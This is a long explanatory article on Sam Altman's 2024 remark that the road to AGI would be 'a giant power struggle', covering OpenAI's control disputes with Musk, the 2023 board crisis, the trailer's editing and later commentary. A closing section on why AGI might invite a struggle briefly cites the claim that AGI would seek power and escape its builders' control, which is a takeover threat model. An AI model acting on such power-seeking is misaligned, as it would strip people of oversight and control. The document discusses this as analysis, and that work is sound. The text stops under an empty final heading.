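# Sam Altman's remark that the road to AGI would be "a giant power struggle"

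## The fights over control of OpenAI before the interview

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In an interview that the podcaster Lex Fridman published on 18 March 2024, Altman said he expected the road to artificial general intelligence to be "a giant power struggle". He was answering a question about the board crisis of November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired him and he got his job back within five days. The crisis was the most public of several fights over who should control OpenAI. An earlier one, in 2017, involved Elon Musk.

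### Why the founders feared a single owner

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions vary widely. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". According to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, OpenAI and its investor Microsoft may have agreed, for their contract, to define AGI as a product generating $100 billion in profits.

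Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, helped to found OpenAI and supplied much of its early money. He later explained why ownership of such a system worried him. Google already had a huge lead in data by 2014, but rivals could still compete through human intelligence and hard work. Musk (2024) argued in *Complaint* that competition becomes nearly impossible once a machine supplies the intelligence. The worry is about concentration of power, where one person, company or government controls advanced AI and nobody else can check it.

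In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that people almost certainly could not stop AI from being developed, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects this message and many others that came out through litigation. By February 2016 Musk was complaining about the "one mind to rule the world philosophy" of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Two months later he wrote that AI's power should be "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person".

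OpenAI (2015) publicly introduced itself as a nonprofit that wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Six months earlier, Altman had privately proposed a much narrower governance structure. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. If the right use was not obvious, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

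### The negotiations with Musk, 2017 to 2018

In 2017 the founders concluded that AGI would take billions of dollars' worth of computing, far more than they could raise in donations. They began to plan a for-profit company, and so had to decide who would own it.

OpenAI (2024) published emails and texts from the time and accused Musk of demanding majority equity, absolute control and the post of chief executive. In September 2017 he proposed a board to which he would appoint four directors, with three seats for Altman, technology chief Greg Brockman and leading scientist Ilya Sutskever. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly. He described a board of twelve to sixteen people on which he would have about a quarter of the influence.

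His co-founders came close to accepting. Then, on 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he did not want that control, yet he insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge. He also said he hated the job. Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, could create an "AGI dictatorship". Sutskever and Brockman shared that fear, and saw no sense in building a structure that would let Musk create one. They did not accept his assurance that they could always leave, because they believed that once the company was truly on track to AGI, it would matter more than any individual in it.

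They also had doubts about Altman. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* highlighted these when the emails appeared. "We don't understand why the CEO title is so important to you," they wrote to him, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. Six years later, Sutskever was one of the directors who dismissed Altman.

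Musk replied nine minutes after the email arrived, saying he had had enough. He told his colleagues they could either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding it until they committed to staying. In his lawsuit, Musk quotes this reply as a defence of the nonprofit against colleagues who wanted to turn it into a business, but his account of those weeks leaves out the terms he had asked for.

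In 2026, Musk testified about his bid for control of OpenAI at the trial of a later version of his claims. Newsday (2026) reported his testimony that he had sought a majority stake and four of seven board seats, but that new shareholders would have diluted his share, as happened at Tesla, where he now holds around 15%. OpenAI's lawyers replied that he had given no assurance that he would ever give up his board majority. According to DW, Altman told the jury that Musk had first suggested taking 90% of the equity himself, and had said he might pass the company on to his children.

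In November 2017 Brockman wrote in his private notes that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him, and Musk's lawyers put that line before the court. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) prints longer extracts and presents them as the thoughts of people who refused Musk's conditions because accepting them would have been deceptive. In one less flattering extract, Brockman admits that "the true answer is that we want him out". The 2017 emails support OpenAI on the central question, since Musk did ask for initial control, but they also show that he described it as temporary. By late September his co-founders no longer trusted him enough to count on his giving it up.

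In January 2018 Musk told them that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". According to OpenAI, he wanted to merge it into Tesla. The others declined, and he stepped down as co-chair in February.

### A board that answered to no shareholders

OpenAI still needed the money, and in March 2019 it announced a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed multiple of their stake, 100 times for the first round, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Every investor signed an agreement that the company's obligation to its Charter came first, even at the cost of their investment. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake, and only directors without one could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

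Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI at first and more than $13 billion by 2024, but according to the Fletcher School at Tufts University, it got no seat on the nonprofit board. The directors could dismiss the chief executive without asking any investor. They also decided when OpenAI had reached AGI, which mattered financially to Microsoft because its licence covered only technology short of AGI.

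Altman presented all this as a strength. In written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023, which Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* reproduces, he described a for-profit subsidiary "fully controlled by the Nonprofit" and directors whose duty was to the mission of safe and broadly beneficial AGI. (The caps are gone now. Since October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, investors have held ordinary shares, while the nonprofit keeps 26% of the company and the right to appoint and replace its directors.)

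At the end of 2020, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left with several colleagues. They had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about how to develop powerful AI safely, but they made no public bid for control of the company. In 2021 they founded Anthropic, which grew into one of OpenAI's main competitors.

### Five days in November 2023

By autumn 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other three were independent and held no equity: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

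On Friday 17 November the board removed Altman as chief executive and as a director. OpenAI (2023) announced that, after a review, the directors had concluded that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered their work. They gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on as an employee. He quit the same day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed a report that three more people had left, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research. The directors had not consulted OpenAI's largest investors, and Fortune (2023) noted that the company's structure later drew criticism for this.

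The directors immediately came under pressure from inside and outside the company to reverse their decision. Murati, whom they had chosen to replace Altman, championed his return. On Sunday 19 November they replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, Shear threatened to resign unless they produced evidence of wrongdoing by Altman. Investors and lawyers also pressed the directors. Musk alleges that a lawyer for OpenAI warned Toner that investors could bring claims against the directors if the company failed, and that Toner regarded this as intimidation. On paper, the directors owed investors no duty to prevent such a failure.

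By Monday 20 November, Microsoft had announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI group, and it let OpenAI's staff know that they could follow. Good Morning America reported that nearly all of the roughly 800 employees signed a letter calling for the board to resign and for Altman to return. Sutskever said he regretted his part in the dismissal. The directors still had their formal powers, but they now risked losing the company's staff to Microsoft.

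On Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats, and D'Angelo kept his. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Neither Altman nor Brockman regained a seat at that point. Microsoft was given a non-voting observer on the board. Musk alleges that Altman made the three resignations a condition of his return and picked the new directors himself. In his message to staff, which OpenAI published on 29 November, Altman described a joint settlement. He thanked D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner for working towards a solution that served the mission, and wrote that he had "zero ill will" towards Sutskever.

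### The directors' reasons and Altman's answer

For months the directors gave little explanation beyond the word "candid", and people speculated about their reasons. One popular theory was that a technical breakthrough, a project called Q*, had frightened them. Musk repeated this theory in his lawsuit.

Toner rejected that theory in an interview with the TED AI Show in May 2024, two months after Fridman's episode. Fortune (2024) reported her saying that Altman had for years made the board's work difficult by "withholding information, misrepresenting things that were happening at the company" and in some cases lying outright. She said the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also said Altman had not told the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. After she published a research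 paper he disliked, she said, he began lying to other directors to push her off the board.

In March 2024 Altman spoke publicly about the dispute behind that last accusation. He said he had believed a former director was harming OpenAI through some of her actions, and he apologised for not handling the matter with more grace and care. He and Toner both describe a conflict over her place on the board, but she says he lied during it, and he did not admit to that in his apology. He gave a fuller account of the crisis to Fridman.

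By then, the law firm WilmerHale had investigated the events for the new board, interviewing dozens of people and reviewing more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings on 8 March 2024. The lawyers found that a breakdown of trust had caused the dismissal and that the board's statement of 17 November had given its reasons accurately. They also found that worries about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances had not driven the decision. This fits Toner's account better than it may seem to, because her complaint about the safety processes was that Altman had misinformed the board about them.

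The rest of the summary was more favorable to Altman. According to the summary, the directors had acted within their rights but in haste, without a full inquiry and without letting him answer their concerns, and his conduct "did not mandate removal". The summary contains no finding on whether he had misled them. Taylor and Summers, who joined the board under the settlement that brought Altman back, oversaw the review. OpenAI did not publish the full report, as OODA Loop (2024) noted. Taylor told reporters that the old board had "acted in good faith".

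On the same day, three new directors joined the board: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former senior executive at Sony; and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery-delivery company Instacart. Altman returned with them, so ten days before the episode came out he again had a seat on the board that could dismiss him.

### Musk goes to court

Musk had reopened the older fight a week before the review appeared. On 29 February 2024 he sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in San Francisco for breach of contract, among other claims. He argued that the founders had agreed to build AGI as a nonprofit for the benefit of humanity, but that OpenAI had become a "de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft. He also asked the court to determine whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, already counted as AGI. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged breach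 of contract* (2024) observed that such a ruling could affect the partnership with Microsoft. Musk used the board crisis as evidence, arguing that because the directors decide when AGI has arrived, and Altman and Microsoft had chosen the new directors, the board had every reason never to declare it.

OpenAI (2024) responded on 5 March by publishing some of the old emails and claiming that Musk himself had wanted "majority equity, initial board control, and to be CEO". Fortune (2024) reported on 12 March that OpenAI's lawyers had called the suit "frivolous" and "incoherent" in court. The case was still open when Fridman released the interview on 18 March.

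## What Altman said in March 2024, and how the trailer changed it

The remark comes three minutes into the video. Fridman had opened the interview by asking Altman to take him through the board crisis. Altman called it "the most painful professional experience of my life", but he was also glad it had happened fairly early. He said he had thought "something crazy and explosive" would happen between OpenAI's founding and the creation of AGI, and that there might be more to come.

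### The exchange from 3:02 to 3:37

The fullest record is the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, which a person typed up and which carries a warning that it may contain errors. At 3:02 Fridman suggested that Altman had sensed "some kind of power struggle" coming, a phrase Altman had not used. Altman took it up at 3:08, saying, "The road to AGI should be a giant power struggle." He started another sentence, "The world should…", but broke off and said, "Well, not should. I expect that to be the case."

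Fridman answered at some length that people in Altman's position had to keep working on their board structure, their organisation, their choice of colleagues and how they communicate, in order to "deescalate the power struggle as much as possible". "Yeah," Altman replied at 3:37. Fridman added "Pacify it", and Altman moved on, saying that the crisis now felt like something in the past and that he was too busy to think about it much.

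Much of this passage is Fridman's. He supplied the phrase "power struggle" and the idea of calming it down, and Altman agreed to that idea in one word. Fridman also credited Altman with the advice to iterate ("like you said"), although Altman had said nothing like it earlier in the interview. Altman contributed the word "giant", the setting ("the road to AGI") and the prediction.

Still, Fridman was hardly putting words in Altman's mouth, since Altman himself used stronger language than "power struggle". Over the next quarter of an hour he called the crisis "a battle fought in public", said that he and the old directors had chosen new board members "on the battlefield", and remarked on what one learns about adrenaline "in wartime".

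### Two senses of "should"

Altman's correction matters because "should" has two common meanings. Merriam-Webster lists one for "obligation, propriety, or expediency", as in "you should brush your teeth after each meal", and another for what is probable or expected, as in "they should be here by noon". Under the first meaning, Altman was recommending a giant power struggle, while under the second he was forecasting one.

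With "I expect that to be the case", Altman settled on a forecast. "That" refers to the giant power struggle, so the correction covers his first sentence as well as the unfinished one. It is unclear what he meant a few seconds earlier. He may have intended a prediction all along and then noticed how it sounded. The abandoned sentence slightly suggests otherwise, since "The world should…" usually begins a piece of advice, though he could also have been about to say that the world should expect a struggle.

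The linguist Bridget Copley showed in *So-called epistemic should* (2004) that the predictive "should" is weaker than "will". "Zoe should win, in fact, she will win" sounds natural, but the reverse order sounds odd. A speaker can even say, without contradiction, that Max should be there but she has no idea whether he is. On Copley's analysis, the speaker is describing what happens if things take their normal course, and merely expects that they will. Altman's replacement, "expect", is a little firmer, because it would be strange to say "I expect Max is there, but I have no idea whether he is." It is still an expectation, and he gave no date or probability for it.

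### What the trailer left out

The episode opens with a trailer of four short clips. In it, Altman says that the road to AGI should be a giant power struggle, and then, "I expect that to be the case." The trailer cuts the six words he said in between: "The world should… Well, not should."

The false start cut from the trailer contained Altman's retraction of "should". Cutting a false start is ordinary editing, and anyone who kept watching heard the whole exchange less than three minutes later. But in the trailer the second sentence follows "should" as if to confirm it, when in the interview it replaces it. A listener who takes the first sentence as a forecast will find the second redundant. The easiest way to give each sentence its own meaning is to hear them as "it ought to be a struggle, and I think it will be", which is the reading Altman had ruled out.

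The order of the clips changed the remark too.

| Clip in the trailer | Place in the interview | Subject at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Altman: computing power will be "the currency of the future" | 1:10:01 | Why the world should build much more of it |
| Altman: "quite capable systems" by the end of the decade | Answer beginning at 1:32:31 | When people will build AGI |
| Altman: "a giant power struggle" | 3:08 | The board crisis |
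| Fridman: "Whoever builds AGI first gets a lot of power" | 1:37:59 | Whether Altman trusts himself with that power |

In order, the trailer's four clips are about a precious commodity, remarkable machines within a few years, a giant power struggle, and the power that awaits whoever gets to AGI first. The third clip comes from the opening minutes of the conversation, and the other three come from a stretch of less than half an hour late in it. Together they form a coherent story about a race for a prize, which nobody tells in the interview. The trailer leaves out the boardroom context and stops at Fridman's question, about an hour and a half before viewers hear Altman's answer.

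The second clip also left out the part of Altman's answer that least fits the story of a race, his doubt that there was a clear finishing line. Before giving his forecast, he called the question of when AGI will arrive "very poorly formed", because people mean such different things by the term. He described AGI as a mile marker, "closer to a beginning" than to an ending, which people would cross "fuzzily". When Fridman asked shortly afterwards whether he had in mind a transition on the scale of the singularity, the hypothetical point at which machine intelligence transforms civilisation beyond recognition, he said, "No, definitely not."

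### Transcripts and summaries that follow the short version

Software transcripts of the video confirm that Altman corrected himself. transcript.lol's *Sam Altman* has the short wording in the trailer and then, at 3:08, "Like the world should, well not should". Fireflies' *Lex Fridman Podcast* also has both, with more erratic punctuation. But the Fireflies page first shows a preview that ends before the interview reaches the remark, so someone who does not open the full text sees only the trailer's wording.

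Another transcript, ceointerviews.ai's *Sam Altman* (2024), has the trailer's exact wording in the interview itself, at 9:54. It follows the audio version of the episode, which has no trailer, but the software that tidied the text removed the correction and Altman's "Yeah" along with hesitations and false starts. (The time differs from the video's because the audio version starts with several minutes of advertisements. Lex Fridman Podcast's *Sam Altman*, the episode page, lists the board discussion at 7:51 in the audio and 1:05 in the video.) The transcript is also unreliable in other ways, and among other errors it misattributes some of Fridman's reflections on "board structures, on power dynamics" to Altman.

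Automatic summaries went further and blended the last two clips of the trailer into a single opinion. Deciphr AI's *Sam Altman* quotes the short version twice. Both times, Fridman's line about whoever builds AGI first appears directly beneath it, with no sign that a second person is speaking. Its comments mention a "race for technological supremacy". recall.it's *Sam Altman* (2024), dated the day the episode came out, also attributes to Altman the view that the road to AGI is a power struggle "with whoever builds it first gaining significant power". The same summary misdates the board crisis to 2022 and names Stability AI, an unrelated company, as OpenAI's opponent in Musk's lawsuit.

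The notes on one personal site, *Sam Altman*, turn the remark into a forecast of rivalry "between entities vying to lead the way in AGI". videohighlight.com's *Sam Altman* contains both readings. In its account of the trailer, the first developers of AGI gain influence. Its account of the interview, a few paragraphs later, covers power struggles within companies and how to reduce them. This is much closer to the conversation, although the idea of reducing them was Fridman's. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who took his own notes for his newsletter thezvi, kept the words "not should".

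A reader who looks up the quotation can easily find a transcript or summary that supports the wrong version, but this doesn't show how many people encountered the remark in its short form.

### How wide a struggle did he mean?

Read narrowly, the remark is about OpenAI's board, the subject of Fridman's question and of his reply. Asked whether the old board had too much power, Altman said boards are supposed to have a lot, but the directors of a nonprofit "don't really answer to anyone but themselves". He said OpenAI's board should ideally answer "to the world as a whole", as far as was practical. The old board had shrunk from nine members to six in about a year and could not agree on whom to add.

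He also said he had felt that he needed new board members if he was to return, which supports part of Musk's allegation that he made the old directors' departures a condition. But he denied choosing their replacements alone. He said that Larry Summers was one of the old directors' suggestions, that he had proposed Bret Taylor even before that weekend, and that the directors and the executives they had tried to overrule were looking for people both sides could accept.

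Altman expected more trouble, though. At 5:18 he said that this was probably not OpenAI's last "high-stress moment", and that the company needed a structure able to withstand "a lot of pressure in the world", which he expected to grow as AGI came closer. At 22:04, one sentence after calling the crisis "a perfect storm of weirdness", he called it "a preview for me of what's going to happen" as the stakes rise. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, since a perfect storm is a freak coincidence and a preview implies more to come. The preview description fits better with what he had said at 3:08. At 22:04 he also concluded that OpenAI needed "robust governance structures and processes and people".

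Later in the interview he mentioned several other conflicts that a reader could file under the same heading:

- Musk had wanted "total control" of OpenAI before he left.
- During the crisis, outsiders were trying to break the company apart and recruit its staff.
- State actors were trying to infiltrate OpenAI ("They're trying"), and he thought it reasonable to assume that they would try harder over time.
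- AI would get caught up in "left versus right wars", as he thought anything of consequence does.
- The chance that someone would eventually shoot him was "not zero".

He did not call any of these a power struggle, and he never went back to the phrase. They show that he foresaw many kinds of conflict, but we can only guess whether he had them in mind at 3:08.

Competition between companies matters most here, because the trailer seems to be about that. When Fridman asked about Google, Meta and Musk's company xAI, Altman said that competition brings better products and faster, cheaper innovation. But "if we're not careful", he said, it could feed an arms race "that I'm nervous about". He felt the pressure of such a race himself "in some ways". He wanted AGI to come soon, followed by a "slow takeoff" in which AI would grow more powerful gradually. He assumed that Musk would not "race unsafely",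 and recalled that Musk had posted a silver medal at Jeff Bezos after overtaking him as the world's richest person. He hoped to see less of that as people worked towards AGI.

Altman was thus suggesting that carelessness might bring about an arms race and that care might prevent one. He had attached no such condition to the power struggle at 3:08. Either he was thinking of two different things, or he was more fatalistic at that point than in the seventy-fifth minute. The first explanation seems likelier, given what he and Fridman had been discussing, but "the road to AGI" is a broad phrase and he never said what it covered.

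Fridman came closest to asking him directly at 1:37:59, with the question that ends the trailer, whether Altman trusted himself with the power that would go to whoever built AGI first. Altman did not say yes, but said he "was going to say", and still believed, that it was important that neither he nor any other one person have "total control over OpenAI or over AGI". He then acknowledged that his own dismissal complicated this answer. He had accepted it at first and fought it later. He said he could defend both decisions, but the board had the legal power to fire him and "in practice, it didn't quite work". He called this "its own kind of governance failure", and admitted that it was now harder to look Fridman in the eye and say that the board could simply fire him.

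In his Senate testimony ten months earlier, Altman had offered the nonprofit's control over the company as a safeguard. Now he conceded that the safeguard had failed when the directors tried to use it, and that he had benefited. He did not want "super-voting control", shares that would let him outvote everyone else. He thought that no company should be making these decisions and that governments needed to put "rules of the road" in place. He knew that critics such as the investor Marc Andreessen would accuse him of seeking regulatory capture, in which rules protect the companies they are meant to restrain. He said he was willing to be misunderstood about that.

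In the same answer he separated two ideas that he had run together at 3:08. He did not think that "any one person should" control AGI, or that "any one person will". The second claim is hard to reconcile with the trailer's story, in which somebody comes first and takes the power, because a struggle that left nobody in control would have no outright winner.

The original "should" may therefore have been less of a slip than it sounds. Someone who fears a single owner of AGI might want several parties to keep contesting it, and when Fridman suggested that the board and the people around it could check each other, Altman agreed that "balance of power is a good thing, for sure". But he had taken back "should", said "Yeah" to calming the struggle down, and said he worried about an arms race. Throughout, he was also talking about a struggle between people. Asked next whether he was afraid of losing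 control of the AGI itself, he said that it was not his top worry at the time, although it had worried him more in the past and might again.

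## How commentators used the remark

The remark drew very little comment. The only documented opinion of it from a commentator is a two-word one by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. At least ten other web pages carry the remark in some form, but they are transcripts and summaries of the interview, many of them generated by software. No quotation of it has been documented in a news report, book or research paper from 2024 to 2026.

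### Mowshowitz's notes and the replies to them

Mowshowitz's newsletter has many readers among people concerned about AI safety. *On Lex Fridman's Second Podcast*, published the week after the interview, goes through the whole conversation in order. Its entry for the third minute includes Altman's correction and adds, "Seems right", so Mowshowitz was agreeing with a forecast.

Mowshowitz did not explain why he agreed, and he wrote at the top of the notes that no one big thing in the interview had stood out. In a later entry, he showed little faith in restraint among rivals. When Altman said he assumed that Musk would not race unsafely, Mowshowitz called this "a sentence not selected for its predictive accuracy". He also thought people were investing too little in preventing a loss of control that competition could cause even without a bad actor.

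Mowshowitz's sharpest criticism was of a statement Altman made shortly before the exchange about a power struggle. Altman had said that at times he thought the board crisis would be "one of the worst things to ever happen for AI safety". Mowshowitz asked why, if Altman truly believed that, he had not acted differently. He could have backed Murati as his successor while OpenAI looked for an outside chief executive, which would presumably have been fine for safety. Mowshowitz concluded that Altman's statement was "a confession" that he had been willing to risk safety "to keep power".

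Mowshowitz came back to this when discussing Altman's account of the weekend. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Altman says that by Friday night he was excited about starting "a very focused AGI research effort" elsewhere. On Saturday morning, two directors called to ask about his return. He says he did not want to come back at first, but he thought of his colleagues, partners and shareholders, and told the directors what he would need. Mowshowitz could not make sense of this, because if Altman mainly wanted to steady the company, he could have gone back at once and left the choice of a new board for later, or asked everyone to accept Emmett Shear's leadership in the meantime.

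The notes also appeared on an online forum, where some readers rejected the inference. One called the argument "kind of horrifying" but could not say exactly why, and another supplied several reasons:

- Altman may have believed that a change of chief executive would cost OpenAI its momentum, and that this would be bad for safety because he thought OpenAI more careful than its competitors.
- He may have doubted that OpenAI could find a successor who understood the research, managed people well and cared about safety as much as he did.
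- He may have borne a grudge against people who had just humiliated him. That would reflect badly on him, but it is different from calmly trading the world's safety for a job.
- His worst fears may have been brief, and he may already have felt sure of winning when he escalated the fight.

The second reader thought it "a bit reckless/uncharitable" to rank a man's priorities based on one remark. That is a fair objection to the word "confession", since Altman said he had been afraid but did not say when, or what he had done about it. Still, the first two explanations are a weaker defence than they seem. They assume that safety depended on Altman and his company, and someone who simply wanted to keep his position could sincerely believe that too. Mowshowitz's question about Altman's other options is also still a good one.

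The same reader, who admitted to having only skipped through the interview, complained that Altman had talked as if everyone now agreed that the old directors were wrong. The reader also objected that Altman had dwelt on their inexperience instead of asking whether they had judged him correctly. Nobody in this argument about Altman's appetite for power mentioned his remark about a power struggle, which he made less than two minutes after the sentence they were discussing.

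### Coverage that passed over the remark

Journalists quoted other parts of the interview. *Sam Altman is over GPT-4* (Morris, 2024) reported Altman's opinion that his company's best model "kind of sucks" compared with what he expected to come. It appeared in Fortune, the largest outlet with documented coverage of the interview. *Compute is Going to the Currency of the Future* (videoman, 2024), a very short post on the technology site HackerNoon, quoted the first clip in the trailer rather than the remark about a power struggle.

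The omission is more surprising in an article entirely about the board crisis. *Painful, chaotic, shameful* (Dixit, 2024), written for the Indian magazine Business Today, quotes Altman's first answer and then his description of the "fugue state" that followed the crisis. Altman made the remark between those two passages, which are less than a minute apart. Perhaps a forecast of more conflict did not seem like news so soon after the crisis.

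TweakTown's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman was asked if he trusts himself* came closest to the subject. It covers Fridman's late question about whether Altman trusted himself with AGI, and quotes much of the reply. The writer thought Altman had answered "honourably". The article reports that Altman did not expect a single winner, but omits that he expected a giant power struggle.

### Forecast, admission or endorsement

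Mowshowitz treated the remark as a forecast and agreed with it. Several summaries repeat the forecast without comment on whether it is right. There is no documented example of a commentator quoting the remark as an admission by an interested party or as an endorsement of struggle.

The summaries are not always accurate about the remark's strength or scope. PodNews Insider's newsletter digest *Navigating the Uncharted* calls the quest for AGI a "potential power struggle", which is weaker than what Altman said, since he expected one. The digest also adds Fridman's point about the influence of whoever reaches AGI first. The unsigned summary *Painful Professional Experience* describes the board crisis as "an early instance" of the giant power struggle. Altman did not use those words, but they are a reasonable reading of the interview, since he later described the crisis as a preview.

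The remark, read as an admission, would suit an argument that James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, made in the magazine Noema. Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* quotes his observation that the "loudest prophets of superintelligence" (AI far more capable than the best human experts) are the people building it. O'Sullivan argues that once people accept AGI as inevitable, they stop asking whether anyone should build it and concede that a small group of technologists should decide the future. He names Altman as an example, but the passages on Slashdot do not quote the power-struggle remark.

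His suspicion can also be applied to the remark. If the crisis was one episode in a struggle that AGI was bound to bring, then Altman's own conduct, which the directors had blamed, matters less, so the forecast was convenient for him. But Fridman introduced the phrase "power struggle", and Altman stumbled over his reply, so the remark hardly looks like a prepared defence. Altman admitted that he expected a fight, and he had been a party to the one under discussion, but he did not admit that he wanted power for himself or would do anything in particular to get it.

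No documented commentator has praised or attacked Altman for wanting a struggle. Reading the remark as an endorsement requires taking "should" to mean "ought to" and ignoring the correction. The trailer's shortened wording makes this easy, but even the automatic summaries that followed the trailer mostly treated the remark as a prediction.

The phrase "power struggle" is also too common to show that a writer had Altman's remark in mind. A Slashdot passage uses it to describe the November 2023 board crisis without quoting him.

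### Why AGI might invite a struggle for control

Altman gave no reasons for his forecast, but other writers have made an argument that would support it. They think AGI could give whoever controls it a large and lasting advantage, which would make control worth fighting for. They also think existing institutions might be too weak to restrain the winner.

The argument begins with the speed of research. *Summary of Situational Awareness*, which condenses a 2024 essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, says that AGI would greatly accelerate AI research and that vastly superhuman systems would follow about a year later. A small lead could then become a big one. If automated research ran ten times as fast as human research, a company that reached AGI six months before its nearest rival would make five years' worth of ordinary progress before the rival could begin to speed up.

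Next, the leader turns better AI into power over other people. According to the *Summary of Situational Awareness*, superintelligence would speed up every field of science and technology and so bring a military "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so great that opponents could not successfully resist. The essay applies this to countries and warns that if China developed superintelligence first, the result might be a stable totalitarian regime over the whole world.

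For the advantage to last, the leader must also keep others from catching up. One crude way would be to destroy their computers. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported in October 2026 that Altman had told OpenAI's staff about three proposals the industry had discussed for developing AI safely. In one of them, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on.

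*Liberty by Design*, a work on how democracies should govern AI, warns against automating the military and the executive branch without also strengthening the checks on them. Otherwise, it says, leaders might gain so much power "that we may never be free again". It recommends designing institutions on the assumption that voters will one day elect a would-be tyrant. Today, even a ruler who ignores the courts needs soldiers and officials to carry out orders, and they can refuse. That restraint disappears if they are replaced by machines that obey.

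OpenAI's own crisis is a small example of the same dependence, since the directors gave way and brought the chief executive back when the staff threatened to leave. A company that relied on AI for its research would have much less to fear from such a threat, so its staff would have little leverage if they wanted to restrain a chief executive.

Finally, *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building AGI, suggests a motive for entering the contest. It describes companies and countries that each believe "intelligence equals power" and consider themselves its best steward. Even well-meaning people who believe this have a reason to fight, since they think losing would leave the power to somebody worse. OpenAI's founders had already quarrelled in these terms in 2017. The essay also predicts that a handful of giant companies will absorb much of social and economic life, after which governments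 might take over the companies or, in effect, be taken over by them.

The remark supports only part of this argument. It shows that the head of a leading AI company expected a struggle, but it isn't evidence about whether the winner could keep what they won. A struggle could break out even if they couldn't, because people fight over prizes they mistakenly believe in.

Belief in the prize was strong among AI companies in 2025. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) collects predictions by their leaders: Amodei thought that AI smarter than Nobel laureates in most relevant fields could arrive "as early as 2026", Altman was confident that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, and Hassabis put human-level AI "probably three to five years away". The paper argues that most of these leaders also advocated racing. In July 2025 it nevertheless expressed doubt that a race to AGI was under way, although it acknowledged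 that some participants seemed to think so. It also notes that a scenario by the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues predicts a race between the United States and China without endorsing it. Altman drew the same distinction between predicting and endorsing when he took back "should".

### Whether anyone could stay ahead

The best objection to the argument is that nobody may be able to hold a lasting lead. Several developers could reach AGI at about the same time, and customers everywhere could use their systems. No one would then have a monopoly on machine intelligence, and each owner could use its AI to defend itself against the others. Altman himself made a version of this objection in the answer TweakTown quoted. He thought AGI was "too big of a thing now" for one person to control, and that its development was "happening throughout society in a good and healthy way".

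Parts of the case for a decisive advantage also support the objection. The *Summary of Situational Awareness* describes China as still competitive, and warns that American safety efforts will be mostly irrelevant if others steal a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. A lead that theft can undo so easily is not very secure. The essay also calls electricity a bottleneck for building more data centres, though one that the United States could overcome with natural gas. Even with better software, power stations and weapons factories would take time to build.

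A lot depends on how fast the leader is moving when the others arrive. If research goes at its ordinary pace, a rival three months behind is a close competitor. If AI makes research ten times faster, those three months amount to two and a half years of ordinary progress, and the rival may be too late. Wide access helps only if people can use something close to the best system. A company can sell an older model to the whole world while keeping a much stronger one for its own use, and it can also cut its customers off.

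*Keep the Future Human* questions instead whether any person would win the struggle. It expects AGI to "absorb and seek power rather than grant it", so that the company or country that won the race would lose control to the system it had built. If that is right, none of the contestants can gain the power they are fighting over, though they might fight just as hard for as long as they believed they could.

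The objection about rivals weakens the idea of a permanent winner more than it weakens Altman's forecast. If several developers remain close together, each has reason to worry that another will pull ahead, and none can end the contest. A long contest among near equals would fit both his forecast and his belief that no one person would end up in control.

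## Contests over control of AI since 2024, and Altman's later statements

Musk withdrew his first lawsuit in June 2024 and filed a new one in federal court that August. By the end of the year, OpenAI was planning to remove its business from the nonprofit's control, and Musk had asked the court to block the plan. In February 2025, he offered to buy OpenAI.

### Musk's offer and the "ring of power" question

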